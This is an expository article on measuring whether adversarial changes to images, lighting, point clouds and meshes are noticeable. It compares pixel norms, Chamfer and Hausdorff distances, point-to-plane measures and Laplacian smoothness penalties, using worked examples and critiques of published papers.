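# Measuring whether adversarial changes to shape and lighting are noticeable, without pixel norms

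## Why pixel norms do not fit changes to shape and lighting

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. The familiar kind is a photograph with a little noise added to its pixels, so that people still see a panda but an image classifier reports a gibbon. Instead of editing pixels, an attacker can also change the scene in front of the camera by bending an object's surface or altering the light on it. Researchers call either change a perturbation, and they want to know whether a person would notice it.

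Early on, researchers studying pixel edits chose a convenient test: they measured the difference between the original and edited images with a pixel norm, and treated any change below a small threshold as invisible. Experiments with people have since shown that this is not a very good test even for noise. It fails for changes to shape and lighting because a change that is hard to notice in the scene can alter the pixel values greatly, while a change that looks wrong can alter them very little.

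### How a small norm came to stand for "too small to see"

To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Subtract the original list from the altered one and the result is the perturbation $\delta$. An L-p norm sums up its size in a single figure:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Most of the literature uses one of three L-p distances, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change by very little. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on L∞ lets any number of pixels change by up to that limit. All the images within a fixed distance of the original form an L-p ball.

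Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original. They judged this by looking at the pictures, and used the norm only as the quantity to minimize in the search.

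*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for using L∞. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that in every pixel. This argument about cameras and file formats is sound, but the same paper also attacks handwritten digits with an allowance of 0.25, about 64 of the 255 steps, because people can still read the digits. The paper therefore uses the L∞ bound both for changes too small for a sensor to record and for much larger changes that leave a digit readable. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) later made the second use explicit, describing norms as a convenient way to extend an image's label to nearby images.

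Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a general formulation in which the defender chooses a set of allowed perturbations, which ought to capture perceptual similarity, and trains the model against the worst one. They used the L∞ ball as their set and left better notions of similarity to future research, but most of the field kept using the ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same "standard rules", in which the attacker receives a random image and may add any perturbation inside the ball. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of these assumed without evidence that the norm matched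 human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest offered no justification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still defines an adversarial example by a radius around the original input.

### What people notice inside and outside the ball

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that an Lp ball can exclude images that look like the original and include images that do not. A small colour photograph looks much the same after a slight rotation or shift, yet in their two examples at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, some by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and people then read the digits correctly only 3% of the time. They designed those digits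 to mislead people as well as networks, so the result shows what the ball permits but is little evidence of what a typical attack produces. However, ordinary attacks can also mislead people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes perturbations within 8/255, a very common L∞ limit, that fooled a robust model and "not infrequently" changed what people saw.

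A different norm would not help. Sen and colleagues asked people to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different, and analysed responses from the 42 participants who passed their attention checks. In one comparison, the perturbation changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat by the same amount. The median participant noticed the change at 62 steps when those values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Two perturbations that change equally many values by equal amounts have equal L-p norms for every p, so no choice of p can explain the gap. Neither structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, nor distances between the features of a trained network fit people's judgements. The rarely used L3 norm came closest, but still varied widely.

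Changes within the usual pixel limits are also easier to notice than their reputation suggests. In the trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted most altered images at limits of 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255. Visibility at a given limit depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at a limit of 16/255, and its ten participants picked out 84% of one attack's images and about 30% for each of two others. Each participant had to choose 20 of 40 images, all of them altered, so the percentages show that some attacks were more visible than others at the same limit, but not how visible each one was.

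### From a scene to its pixels

An attacker who changes shape or lighting controls pixel values only indirectly, through a renderer. A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a scene, which consists of a surface, a material, a light and a camera. The surface is usually a mesh, a set of vertices joined into triangles. Laser scanners and depth cameras instead produce point clouds, which are sets of unconnected points sampled from the surface.

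For each pixel, the renderer finds the patch of surface that the camera sees there and works out how much light that patch sends back. On a matt surface the answer depends heavily on the normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the surface. With one distant lamp,

$$\text{pixel value} = \rho \, u \, \max(0, \mathbf{n}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell})$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light the material reflects, $u$ the strength of the lamp, $\mathbf{n}$ the normal and $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ the direction towards the lamp. The product $\mathbf{n}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a patch that faces the lamp is bright and a patch that turns away goes dark. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, use this model with light arriving from all directions. It ignores shadows and light that bounces from one object to another. In a mesh each triangle has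 its own normal, so moving one vertex tilts every triangle that meets there and changes the shading of all of them.

A simple example shows the effect on pixel norms. A flat matt panel fills a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in proportion to the light. A lamp stands 45 degrees off the panel's normal, and every pixel reads 0.50. Turning the lamp up by 10% raises every pixel to 0.55. A different change leaves the lamp at its original brightness and presses a shallow crease into the panel, 20 pixels wide and 20 high. One wall of the crease leans 3 degrees towards the lamp and brightens to 0.525, while the other leans 3 degrees away and darkens to 0.473.

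| | Lamp 10% brighter | Shallow crease |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 10,000 | 400 |
| L2 | 5.0 | 0.52 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Within 8/255 (0.031)? | No | Yes |

The crease is the smaller change under all three norms, and it falls within the common limit while the brighter lamp exceeds it. Yet few people would find a lamp that is 10% brighter odd. The crease puts a light strip next to a dark one, 11% apart, on a panel that should be flat. The owner of a car would call that crease damage on a door, but no one would remark on it on a crumpled paper bag. Pixel norms do not depend on what the object is supposed to look like.

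Data from Sen and colleagues also support this. On a picture of a macaw, people noticed typical attack noise at a median L2 of about 1,049 (in grey steps), but noticed a change spread evenly over the whole image only at about 4,402. The even change moved every value towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast, so it is similar to brightening a lamp but not the same. Liu and colleagues show relit and reshaped objects next to pixel noise of equal L∞, up to 0.82, and the rendered scenes still look like plausible pictures while the noisy images do not. Liu and colleagues use these images to illustrate their proposal to limit the size of changes to lighting and shape parameters instead of pixels, and did not test the images with participants.

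Attackers find such changes with a differentiable renderer, which computes both the image and how each pixel would change if a vertex moved slightly or a light grew slightly stronger. They combine this with how the classifier's output would change with each pixel to work out how to alter the scene.

### Limit, penalty or reported number

If researchers don't measure changes in pixels, they need to measure some other quantity, which they can use in three ways. The meaning of a result depends a good deal on how they use it.

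Used as a hard limit, the measure defines the constraint set, which is the set of changes the attack may make. The attack of Mądry and colleagues repeatedly takes a step that increases the model's error, then moves the image back to the nearest point inside the ball. Every result obeys the limit, so the attack success rate is clearly defined as the share of inputs on which the attack fools the model with a change of at most this size. Researchers rarely check whether people notice changes of that size. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) is an exception. Its small panel of six election-security experts looked at physical examples and decided by majority vote which noise levels to count as imperceptible. For L∞ attacks they chose 16/255, twice the common limit.

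A penalty discourages large changes but sets no limit on them. The attack minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for failing to fool the model and one for the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues solved their problem this way. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also uses a penalty, applied to uneven movement of a mesh's vertices, and finds the weight by binary search. When a model is hard to fool, the attack can still succeed by making a bigger change, so a success rate near 100% is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how large the changes were, and on which objects.

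Reported scores are computed after the attack has finished and have no influence on it. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, limits L∞ and then reports SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS uses the features of a trained network to score how different two images look. As the limit rises from 8/255 to 32/255, the average LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.40, and the paper does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible. The attack images in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) have an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper acknowledges that some of the changes are visible on close inspection, which the average does not show.

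Xiao and colleagues report as "distance" the same quantity that their attack penalises, so a low value mostly shows that the optimiser worked. A measure that the attack did not optimise is better evidence of whether a change is noticeable.

### Three claims about what people see

Papers make three different claims about "small" perturbations and often shift from one to another. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished these claims as separate rules for the attacker, and each needs its own experiment.

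A change is label-preserving if people still recognise the object as the same kind of thing. Researchers can test this by showing the original to one group and the altered version to another, then comparing what each group reports seeing. Separate groups are important because someone who has just seen the original is likely to give the altered version the same label. Sharif and colleagues ran this test with 399 people, each of whom saw untouched images, attack images, or images built to mislead people as well as models.

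"Imperceptible" is a much stronger term, meaning that observers cannot tell the change from no change. This can be tested by showing them pairs of images, some altered and some identical, and checking whether they do better than guessing. The result holds only for the conditions of the test because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, detection depends on how long people look and how much they want to find a difference. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues could switch back to the original whenever they liked, which is close to the hardest condition for an attacker.

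A change can be plainly visible yet inconspicuous, meaning that an observer without the original for comparison has no reason to be suspicious. A test of this should show people altered objects mixed with unaltered ones and let them say if something looks off. The changes are inconspicuous if people flag the altered objects no more often than the others. Another study from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* comes close to this test. People sorted 50 images, half of them altered, and flagged 42% of the altered ones at the 16-step limit. However, unlike a passer-by, the participants knew they were looking for perturbations.

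An imperceptible change to an unsuspicious object is also label-preserving and inconspicuous, but neither of those properties implies the other or implies that the change is imperceptible. The brighter lamp is easy to see in a side-by-side comparison but arouses no suspicion. The creased door is still obviously a door, but it looks damaged. A good prosthetic mask can be inconspicuous without preserving the label, since the guard notices nothing odd and takes the wearer for someone else. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe their user studies in one place as showing that the perturbations are "negligible to human perception" and elsewhere as showing that they "will not affect user recognition", which is a far weaker claim.

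The strongest claim, that an altered input is indistinguishable from the original, may also be the least useful to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need this and could not find a compelling example. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, put up with obvious cropping, so the uploader does not need to hide it from them.

Unlike pixel noise, a change in shape can be viewed again from another position or under another light, so a single picture may not show whether people would notice it. When the lamp in the example shines straight at the panel, both walls of the crease darken by 0.14%, a quarter of one grey step. Rounded to 8 bits, the picture is identical to that of the flat panel. People tested with that picture could not see the crease, but it would become visible if the lamp moved.

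## Chamfer and Hausdorff distance: how far the points moved

An image depends on the positions of the camera and light, so many researchers instead compare the altered surface with the original in three dimensions. They represent each surface as a point cloud, then measure the average gap between the two clouds with Chamfer distance or the largest gap with Hausdorff distance.

Both distances are widely used. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) adds a Chamfer distance penalty to an L∞ limit, because the limit alone does not keep a change imperceptible. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reports both distances as evidence of stealth. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls Chamfer distance a "perceptual metric". However, both distances measure only geometry,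 and only experiments with people can show whether they reflect what people perceive.

### Matching points without a list of pairs

An L-p norm can measure how far points moved only if each point's old position is paired with its new one. Xiang, Qi and Li had these pairs when they moved existing points in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), and they used the L2 norm. They also wanted to add points, but an added point has no old position to subtract, so the norm is undefined. Listing the same points in a different order can also make a point-by-point norm large, even though nothing has moved.

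For added points, Xiang and colleagues therefore paired each point with its nearest neighbour in the original cloud. With $A$ for the altered cloud, $B$ for the original and $|A|$ for the number of points in $A$, the two distances in their simplest form are

$$C(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \|a-b\|_2 \qquad H(A \to B) = \max_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} \|a-b\|_2$$

The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances both use the straight-line distance from each point of the altered cloud to the nearest point of the original. The Chamfer distance is the average of these distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. Most attack papers use 1,024 points per object, so measuring every pair of points takes just over a million measurements.

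A one-way distance depends on which cloud it is measured from. Suppose an attacker deletes the handle of a mug. Every remaining point still coincides with an original point, so both distances from the altered cloud to the original are zero. Measured from the original to the altered cloud, both distances are above zero, because the handle's points no longer have anything close to them. *COBRA* (2024), a paper on estimating how objects are positioned, likens the one-way distance to precision or recall for this reason. Xiang and colleagues could safely measure one way because their attacker could neither move nor remove the original points. Several later attacks kept the one-way formula but moved points, so the hole left by a moved patch adds nothing to the score.

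### A spike and a swelling

Two attackers each start with the same 1,024 points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. One pulls a single point straight out by 0.3, and the other moves every point outward by 0.01.

| | One point pulled out by 0.3 | Every point moved out by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.3 | 0.01 |

For the spike, 1,023 of the shortest lines have length zero and one has length 0.3, so the average is 0.3/1,024. The swelling is 34 times as large as the spike by Chamfer distance, but the spike is 30 times as large as the swelling by Hausdorff distance. Hausdorff distance probably gives the right ranking here. The swollen sphere is only 1% bigger, which few people would notice without the original beside it, while a dot floating clear of the surface is easy to spot.

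An attack that minimises Chamfer distance can include a few such dots, because averaging over the whole cloud dilutes their effect on the measure. These dots can also help the attack succeed. Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet, which keeps only the strongest response to each feature from among all the points, so a handful of points can determine its output. They took 250 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and tried to make PointNet misclassify each one as nine other things. The attack had a 100% success rate with either measure. With a Hausdorff penalty, it added 88 points on average, and the furthest lay 0.18 from an object that fits inside a ball of radius 1. With a Chamfer penalty, it added only 51, but the furthest lay 0.42 away. Xiang and colleagues describe the Chamfer outliers as more obvious and suggest combining the two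 measures.

The two distances can also rank published attacks differently. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed to move as few points as possible. Against PointNet, it moved an average of 36 of 1,024 points and succeeded on 89% of objects. A rival method that picked points at random moved 413 and succeeded on 56%. The Chamfer distance of the 36-point attack was about a fifth of its rival's (0.00016 against 0.00075), but its Hausdorff distance was more than seven times as large (0.019 against 0.0025). Kim and colleagues cite both distances as evidence that their examples are hard to perceive, but in this comparison only the Chamfer distance supports that claim. They also attacked scans of real furniture and judged the moved points indistinguishable from ordinary noise. That is plausible, so the same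 Hausdorff distance may be harder to notice on a rough scan than on a clean computer model.

Sometimes a larger distance makes a change less suspicious. Xiang and colleagues placed three model aeroplanes near a bottle, each at three-tenths of its original size, and fooled PointNet 97% of the time. The aeroplanes are easy to see, but the researchers hope people will take them for other harmless objects nearby, so they are claiming that the aeroplanes are inconspicuous, not imperceptible. From their pictures, they judged that added balls of points looked better close to the bottle, but that aeroplanes looked less suspicious farther away. A penalty on distance still pulls the aeroplanes towards the bottle.

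### One name, many formulas

A Chamfer distance of 0.0003 in one paper and 0.003 in another doesn't necessarily mean the first attack was subtler, because papers calculate the distance differently. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, average plain distances in one direction, as in the formula above. Xiang and colleagues square each distance before averaging, as do Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*. Others measure in both directions and combine the two averages. Kim and colleagues take the larger; Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud*, add them; and *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) takes half the sum. *PointFlow* (2019), which generates new shapes instead of attacking them, prints a formula that sums the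 squared distances without dividing by the number of points.

These choices give very different figures for the same spike and the same swelling. Measuring from the original cloud to the altered one also requires the distance between the vacated spot on the sphere and its closest remaining neighbour. The table uses 0.055, which is typical for 1,024 random points.

| Formula | Example of use | Spike | Swelling |
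|---|---|---|---|
| One-way average | Liu, Yu and Su | 0.00029 | 0.010 |
| One-way average of squares | Xiang and colleagues | 0.000088 | 0.00010 |
| Larger of the two averages | Kim and colleagues | 0.00029 | 0.010 |
| Half the sum of the two averages | *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* | 0.00017 | 0.010 |
| Sum of the two averages | Sun and colleagues | 0.00035 | 0.020 |
| Sum of all squares, both ways | *PointFlow* | 0.093 | 0.20 |

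The value for the spike varies about a thousandfold between formulas. Squaring changes the units and also gives extra weight to long movements. With one-way squared distances, the spike and the swelling score almost the same, and a spike of 0.33 would have scored higher than the swelling. Attacks in two papers may therefore favour different kinds of change even though both minimise "Chamfer distance".

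Hausdorff distances vary in the same way. Xiang and colleagues report an average squared distance of 0.0105 for their added points. Its square root is about 0.10, a tenth of the object's radius. Reading 0.0105 as an unsquared distance would give only about 1% of the radius.

These distances also depend on the object's scale. Xiang and colleagues scale every object to fit a ball of radius 1, Kim and colleagues use a unit cube, and Tsai and colleagues leave the clouds at their original scale. A sphere that fills the ball has to shrink by half to fit the unit cube, which halves every plain distance and quarters every squared one. Averages also depend on the number of points. Among 10,000 points, the spike of 0.3 gives a Chamfer distance of 0.00003 instead of 0.0003, though it sticks out just as far.

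Xiang and colleagues call the Chamfer formula a measurement rather than a distance because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. So if an attacker makes two changes in a row, the combined change can score higher than the two changes' scores added together.

### The distance between an object and itself

A mesh has no fixed set of points, so researchers must sample some before they can compute the Chamfer distance between two meshes. *Diffeomorphic Mesh Deformation via Efficient Optimal Transport for Cortical Surface Reconstruction* (2023) describes the standard method, which is to pick a triangle with probability proportional to its area, pick a random point inside it, and repeat. Sampling the same mesh twice this way produces two different point clouds, and the distance between them is not zero.

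For the sphere, the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. The part of the surface within a straight-line distance $r$ of a given point is a fraction $r^2/4$ of the whole. The chance that all $n$ points of a fresh sample lie further away than $r$ is then $(1-r^2/4)^n$, and the average distance to the nearest one is

$$\int_0^2 \Big(1-\frac{r^2}{4}\Big)^n dr \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}$$

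With 1,024 points this comes to 0.055. By Chamfer distance, two samples of an untouched sphere are therefore more than five times as far apart as the original points and their swollen copies, and almost 190 times as far apart as the clouds with and without the spike. The Hausdorff distance between two untouched samples is typically about 0.17. If a researcher draws a fresh sample from the swollen sphere and compares it with the original points, the Chamfer distance is about 0.057, and chance can easily hide that 0.002 difference from the baseline in a single comparison. Adding points lowers the baseline slowly, and it takes about 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01.

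People who reconstruct shapes have long had to deal with random variation from sampling. *Active 3D Shape Reconstruction from Vision and Touch* (2021) samples 30,000 points from each object and averages three separate computations, so that this variation is not mistaken for a real difference. *ManiFlow* (2022) reports the distance between two independent samples of the true shape as the best score a method could be expected to achieve. *PointFlow* splits 4,096 points into two halves, rebuilds the object from one half and compares the result with the other. It argues that a model should not score better for copying its input exactly than for drawing new points from the same surface.

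Attack papers that edit a point cloud directly usually omit the baseline. They don't need it because they compare the altered points with the original ones, so an unaltered cloud scores exactly zero. The baseline becomes necessary when the points are sampled from a mesh or scanned from a physical object. A Chamfer distance of 0.01 between two scans may then come from the scanning alone. A change that scores below the baseline can still be noticeable. The spike scores far below it and is still clearly visible.

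### Points that slide along the surface

Liu, Yu and Su preferred Chamfer distance to a norm for a different reason. Suppose every point on the sphere moves to its neighbour's position. Each point travels about 0.055, and a point-by-point norm includes all of that movement, but the cloud contains exactly the same positions as before, so its Chamfer distance is zero. An L-p norm is the same whether a point slides along the surface or lifts off it by the same distance. Chamfer distance is smaller for the slide whenever the point ends up near another original point.

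Measuring to the nearest original point still partly counts movement along the surface. A point that stops halfway between two old positions is still on the sphere, but it is almost 0.03 from either of them. So for another of their attacks, Liu, Yu and Su measured Hausdorff distance to the surface itself. They joined the original points into triangles, let each altered point move up to 0.05 from the nearest triangle, and moved it back whenever it went further. Sliding along the surface then adds nothing to the distance, and the result no longer depends on how densely the points lie.

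They tested both attacks on more than 2,000 objects, with and without a simple filter. The filter calculates each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and discards isolated points, those whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Without the filter, the Chamfer attack fooled PointNet every time and the surface attack 90% of the time. With it, the rates fell to 49% and 47%. When they deleted 200 points at random instead, the Chamfer attack still succeeded 99% of the time. A large part of the Chamfer attack's effect must therefore have come from stray points, which a person might notice too.

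Liu, Yu and Su compared these with three attacks that visibly reshape the object, for instance by growing thin sticks out of it, and found that those three succeeded 82% to 87% of the time despite the filter. They say that small changes leave a noisy-looking point cloud, which a filter can clean up, and that the attacks that survive filtering make changes anybody can see.

### Penalties for stray points

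Several researchers have tried to get rid of the stray points. *PWAVEP* (2026), a defence against such attacks, traces the problem to early methods borrowed from images, which often left conspicuous points detached from the surface. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) makes the same complaint and turns to curvature for a remedy. Tsai and colleagues took a more direct route and put the filter's own arithmetic into the attack. For each point $p$ of the altered cloud they compute

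$$d_p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \,\in\, \text{kNN}(p)} \|p-q\|_2^2$$

where kNN stands for the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$ in the same altered cloud. If $d_p$ is above a threshold, which they set at 1.1 times the standard deviation of all the $d_p$, it counts towards the penalty. Otherwise it costs nothing. The attack adds this to a one-way Chamfer penalty.

The formula does not include the original object. The spike has a high $d_p$ because its neighbours are all at least 0.3 away. Swelling the sphere barely increases the penalty, and a large smooth dent wouldn't either. So the kNN penalty must be combined with the Chamfer term to keep the object near its original shape.

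Against PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, the attack survived an outlier filter at least 98% of the time in each of 30 settings when any wrong answer counted as success. The filter was a weak test, because the attack had minimised nearly the same quantity that the filter uses. In a harder test, Tsai and colleagues rebuilt a solid surface from the altered points and drew new points from it at random. The attack had succeeded on practically every object before this step, but afterwards it worked on 89% of the aeroplanes and only 18% of the cars and 16% of the monitors. For cars and monitors, the effect had evidently depended mostly on the positions of the individual points rather than the shape they described. The solid car would therefore have shown a person few noticeable changes, but it would also have been unlikely to fool a scanner.

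They also printed ten of their objects and scanned them again, and seven still fooled the network. Scans of the more complex objects lost many points, and most of those attacks failed.

### Measuring the distance from the surface

If sliding is harmless and lifting is what shows, a measure could count only the lifting. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, adopted a point-to-plane distance for this purpose. They draw the line from the nearest original point to the altered one, keep only the part of it that runs along the surface normal, square that and average over the cloud:

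$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((p'_i - p_{j(i)})\cdot u_{j(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $p'_i$ is an altered point, $p_{j(i)}$ is the original point nearest to it, and $u_{j(i)}$ is the normal there. If a point slides 0.02 along a flat panel and rises 0.005 above it, it ends up 0.0206 from its old position, and nearly all of that distance comes from the slide. Its point-to-plane distance, before squaring, is 0.005.

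Oddly, Liu and Hu's attack moves points only along the normal, the one direction that the point-to-plane measure counts in full. They argue that small movements along the normal amount to zooming the object slightly in or out, like the swelling of the sphere, and they let no point move further than 0.02. Against PointNet, their attack scored 0.093 on the point-to-plane measure, compared with 0.124 for the curvature-based attack and 0.193 for Xiang and colleagues' attack, all at a 100% success rate. After an outlier filter, 90% of their examples still worked, compared with 62% for the curvature-based attack and 17% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. Liu and Hu say the point-to-plane measure follows perceived quality more closely, but they judged their own examples from pictures and did not test them with participants.

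No point moves further than 0.02, so no squared distance can exceed 0.0004, and the reported average of 0.093 is impossible under the printed formula. The scores must be on some other scale, and only their order is useful. The comparison with Xiang and colleagues is also flawed. Liu and Hu list an L2 distance of 0.3032, a Chamfer distance of 0.0003 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0105 for that attack. In the original paper, these averages come from three separate attacks, one that moved points and two that added them, so no single attack had all three scores.

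Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, build the idea into the attack itself. They argue that a point becomes noticeable when it leaves the surface, not simply when it moves, so slightly larger movements should go unnoticed if the points stay on the surface. They train a network on noisy clouds to estimate the direction to the surface from any position in space. At each step, the attack picks a direction that should increase the classifier's error, then bends it towards the surface. It bends the direction more for points that have moved further from their original positions.

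The pull cut the Chamfer distance of attacks on PointNet from 0.00023 to 0.00011 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0052 to 0.0036, and every attack still succeeded. When Tang and colleagues reversed the pull to push points away from the surface, both distances rose slightly above their starting values. They also added the pull to three older attacks, and it lowered both distances for all three.

These results show that the pull works as an optimisation trick, but they are weak evidence for the argument behind it. The L2 distance also fell by about half, from 0.72 to 0.37, so the points moved less as well as in a better direction. The attack on DGCNN, another point-cloud network, fits the argument better, because the points moved slightly further than in Liu and Hu's attack (an L2 distance of 0.62 against 0.55), yet the Chamfer distance was about 40% lower. None of the paper's six measures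 of imperceptibility is the distance to the surface, and no participants looked at the results.

Tang and colleagues also ran Liu and Hu's attack against PointNet. They report a Chamfer distance of 0.00027, while Liu and Hu report 0.0037. The L2 distances go the other way, at 0.53 for Tang and colleagues and 0.14 for Liu and Hu. It seems that Tang and colleagues report squared Chamfer distances and Liu and Hu report unsquared ones, although the formula that Liu and Hu print has a square in it. An L2 distance of 0.53 over 1,024 points means an average squared movement of 0.00028, almost exactly the lower Chamfer figure. An L2 distance of 0.14 means a typical unsquared movement of 0.0045, close to the higher one. Judged by Chamfer distance, the attack therefore looks 13 times subtler in Tang and colleagues' test, even though the points moved nearly four times as far.

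Even a perfect measure of distance from the surface doesn't measure roughness. If each of the sphere's 1,024 points again moves by 0.01, but inward or outward with equal probability, the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are still 0.01, the same as for the swelling, and so is every point's distance from the original surface. But the surface is now rough all over, while the swollen sphere was still smooth, because two neighbours 0.055 apart can differ in height by 0.02, a slope of about 20 degrees.

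## Laplacian smoothness: whether neighbouring points moved together

Neighbouring points moved together on the swollen sphere, but about half of neighbouring pairs moved in opposite directions on the rough one. A Laplacian smoothness penalty measures this difference. It requires a list of which points are neighbours, so researchers usually compute it on a mesh.

The sphere's 1,024 points form a mesh with 3,066 edges between neighbours, each about 0.12 long. When the sphere swells by 0.01, the two ends of an edge move in almost the same direction, and their movements differ by only 0.0012. On the rough sphere, the movements differ by about 0.02 for half of the edges. The penalty, which is the average squared difference, is therefore more than a hundred times as large for the rough sphere. Pulling a single point out by 0.3 gives almost as high a penalty as the roughness (0.00018 against 0.0002),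 because squaring gives large differences more weight.

### Two penalties with one name

Xiao and colleagues adapted the penalty in MeshAdv from a method for smoothing pictures, which adds up the squared colour differences between adjacent pixels. They replaced the colours with the movements of vertices:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$ from its original position, and $N(i)$ is the set of vertices that share an edge with it. An unaltered mesh scores zero however jagged it is, because none of its vertices have moved.

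Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, give the name "Laplacian loss" to a different quantity. Their attack, which they call Mesh Attack, penalises the distance between each vertex and the centre of its neighbours:

$$\sum_i \Big\| v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{k \in N(i)} v_k \Big\|_2^2$$

This formula uses only positions from the altered mesh, so it measures the roughness of the finished object rather than the roughness of the change. An object with sharp edges has a high score even before an attack. Suppose a row of vertices 0.01 apart runs up one face of a box and over a right-angled edge. The vertex on the edge lies 0.0071 from the midpoint of its two neighbours, which adds 0.00005 to the penalty. If the attack cuts the edge off by moving that vertex to the midpoint, the penalty for the row falls by half, whereas MeshAdv's penalty would rise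 from zero. Shrinking the whole object by 1% also lowers Mesh Attack's penalty, by 2%, so the attack needs other terms to hold the shape in place.

Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, require only the deformation to be smooth because, they argue, smoothing the shape itself would remove its detail. A third formula, from *Pixel2Mesh* (2018), a system that builds a mesh from a single photograph, also preserves detail. It penalises how much a deformation changes each vertex's offset from the centre of its neighbours, so a sharp edge is not penalised as long as it stays as it was.

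The version without a reference shape makes more sense in reconstruction, where there is no original mesh to preserve and a smooth surface is a reasonable first guess. *Convolutional Neural Shading for High-Quality 3D Reconstruction from Multi-View Images* (2026) still uses it. An attacker has an original mesh, so MeshAdv's version is usually the better measure of what changed.

### What a wave costs

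Suppose an attacker presses a wave into a flat surface. Its height from the midline to a crest is $a$, its wavelength is $w$, and a row of vertices spaced $h$ apart crosses it. The average squared difference between the movements of neighbouring vertices is

$$2a^2 \sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi h}{w}\Big)$$

For Mesh Attack's penalty, the average per vertex is the same expression with the sine raised to the fourth power. When the wave height and vertex spacing are both 0.01, MeshAdv's penalty is 0.0001 for a wave of length 0.04 and 0.0000002 for a wave of length 1. The table shows the penalty for shorter waves as a multiple of the penalty for the longest.

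| Wavelength | Difference between neighbours (MeshAdv) | Distance from neighbours' centre (Mesh Attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 507 | 257,000 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 9,400 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 615 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four waves are equally high, so a limit on how far points may move would barely distinguish between them. Mesh Attack's penalty averages 0.00005 per vertex for the wave with the shortest wavelength, the same as for a vertex on the untouched edge of the box.

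MeshAdv's penalty therefore does little to limit gradual bending. A wave of length 1 can be 22 times as high as the shortest wave, or 0.225, and incur the same penalty. On an object 2 units across, that is a large bend, which people might not notice on a cushion but would certainly notice on a ruler.

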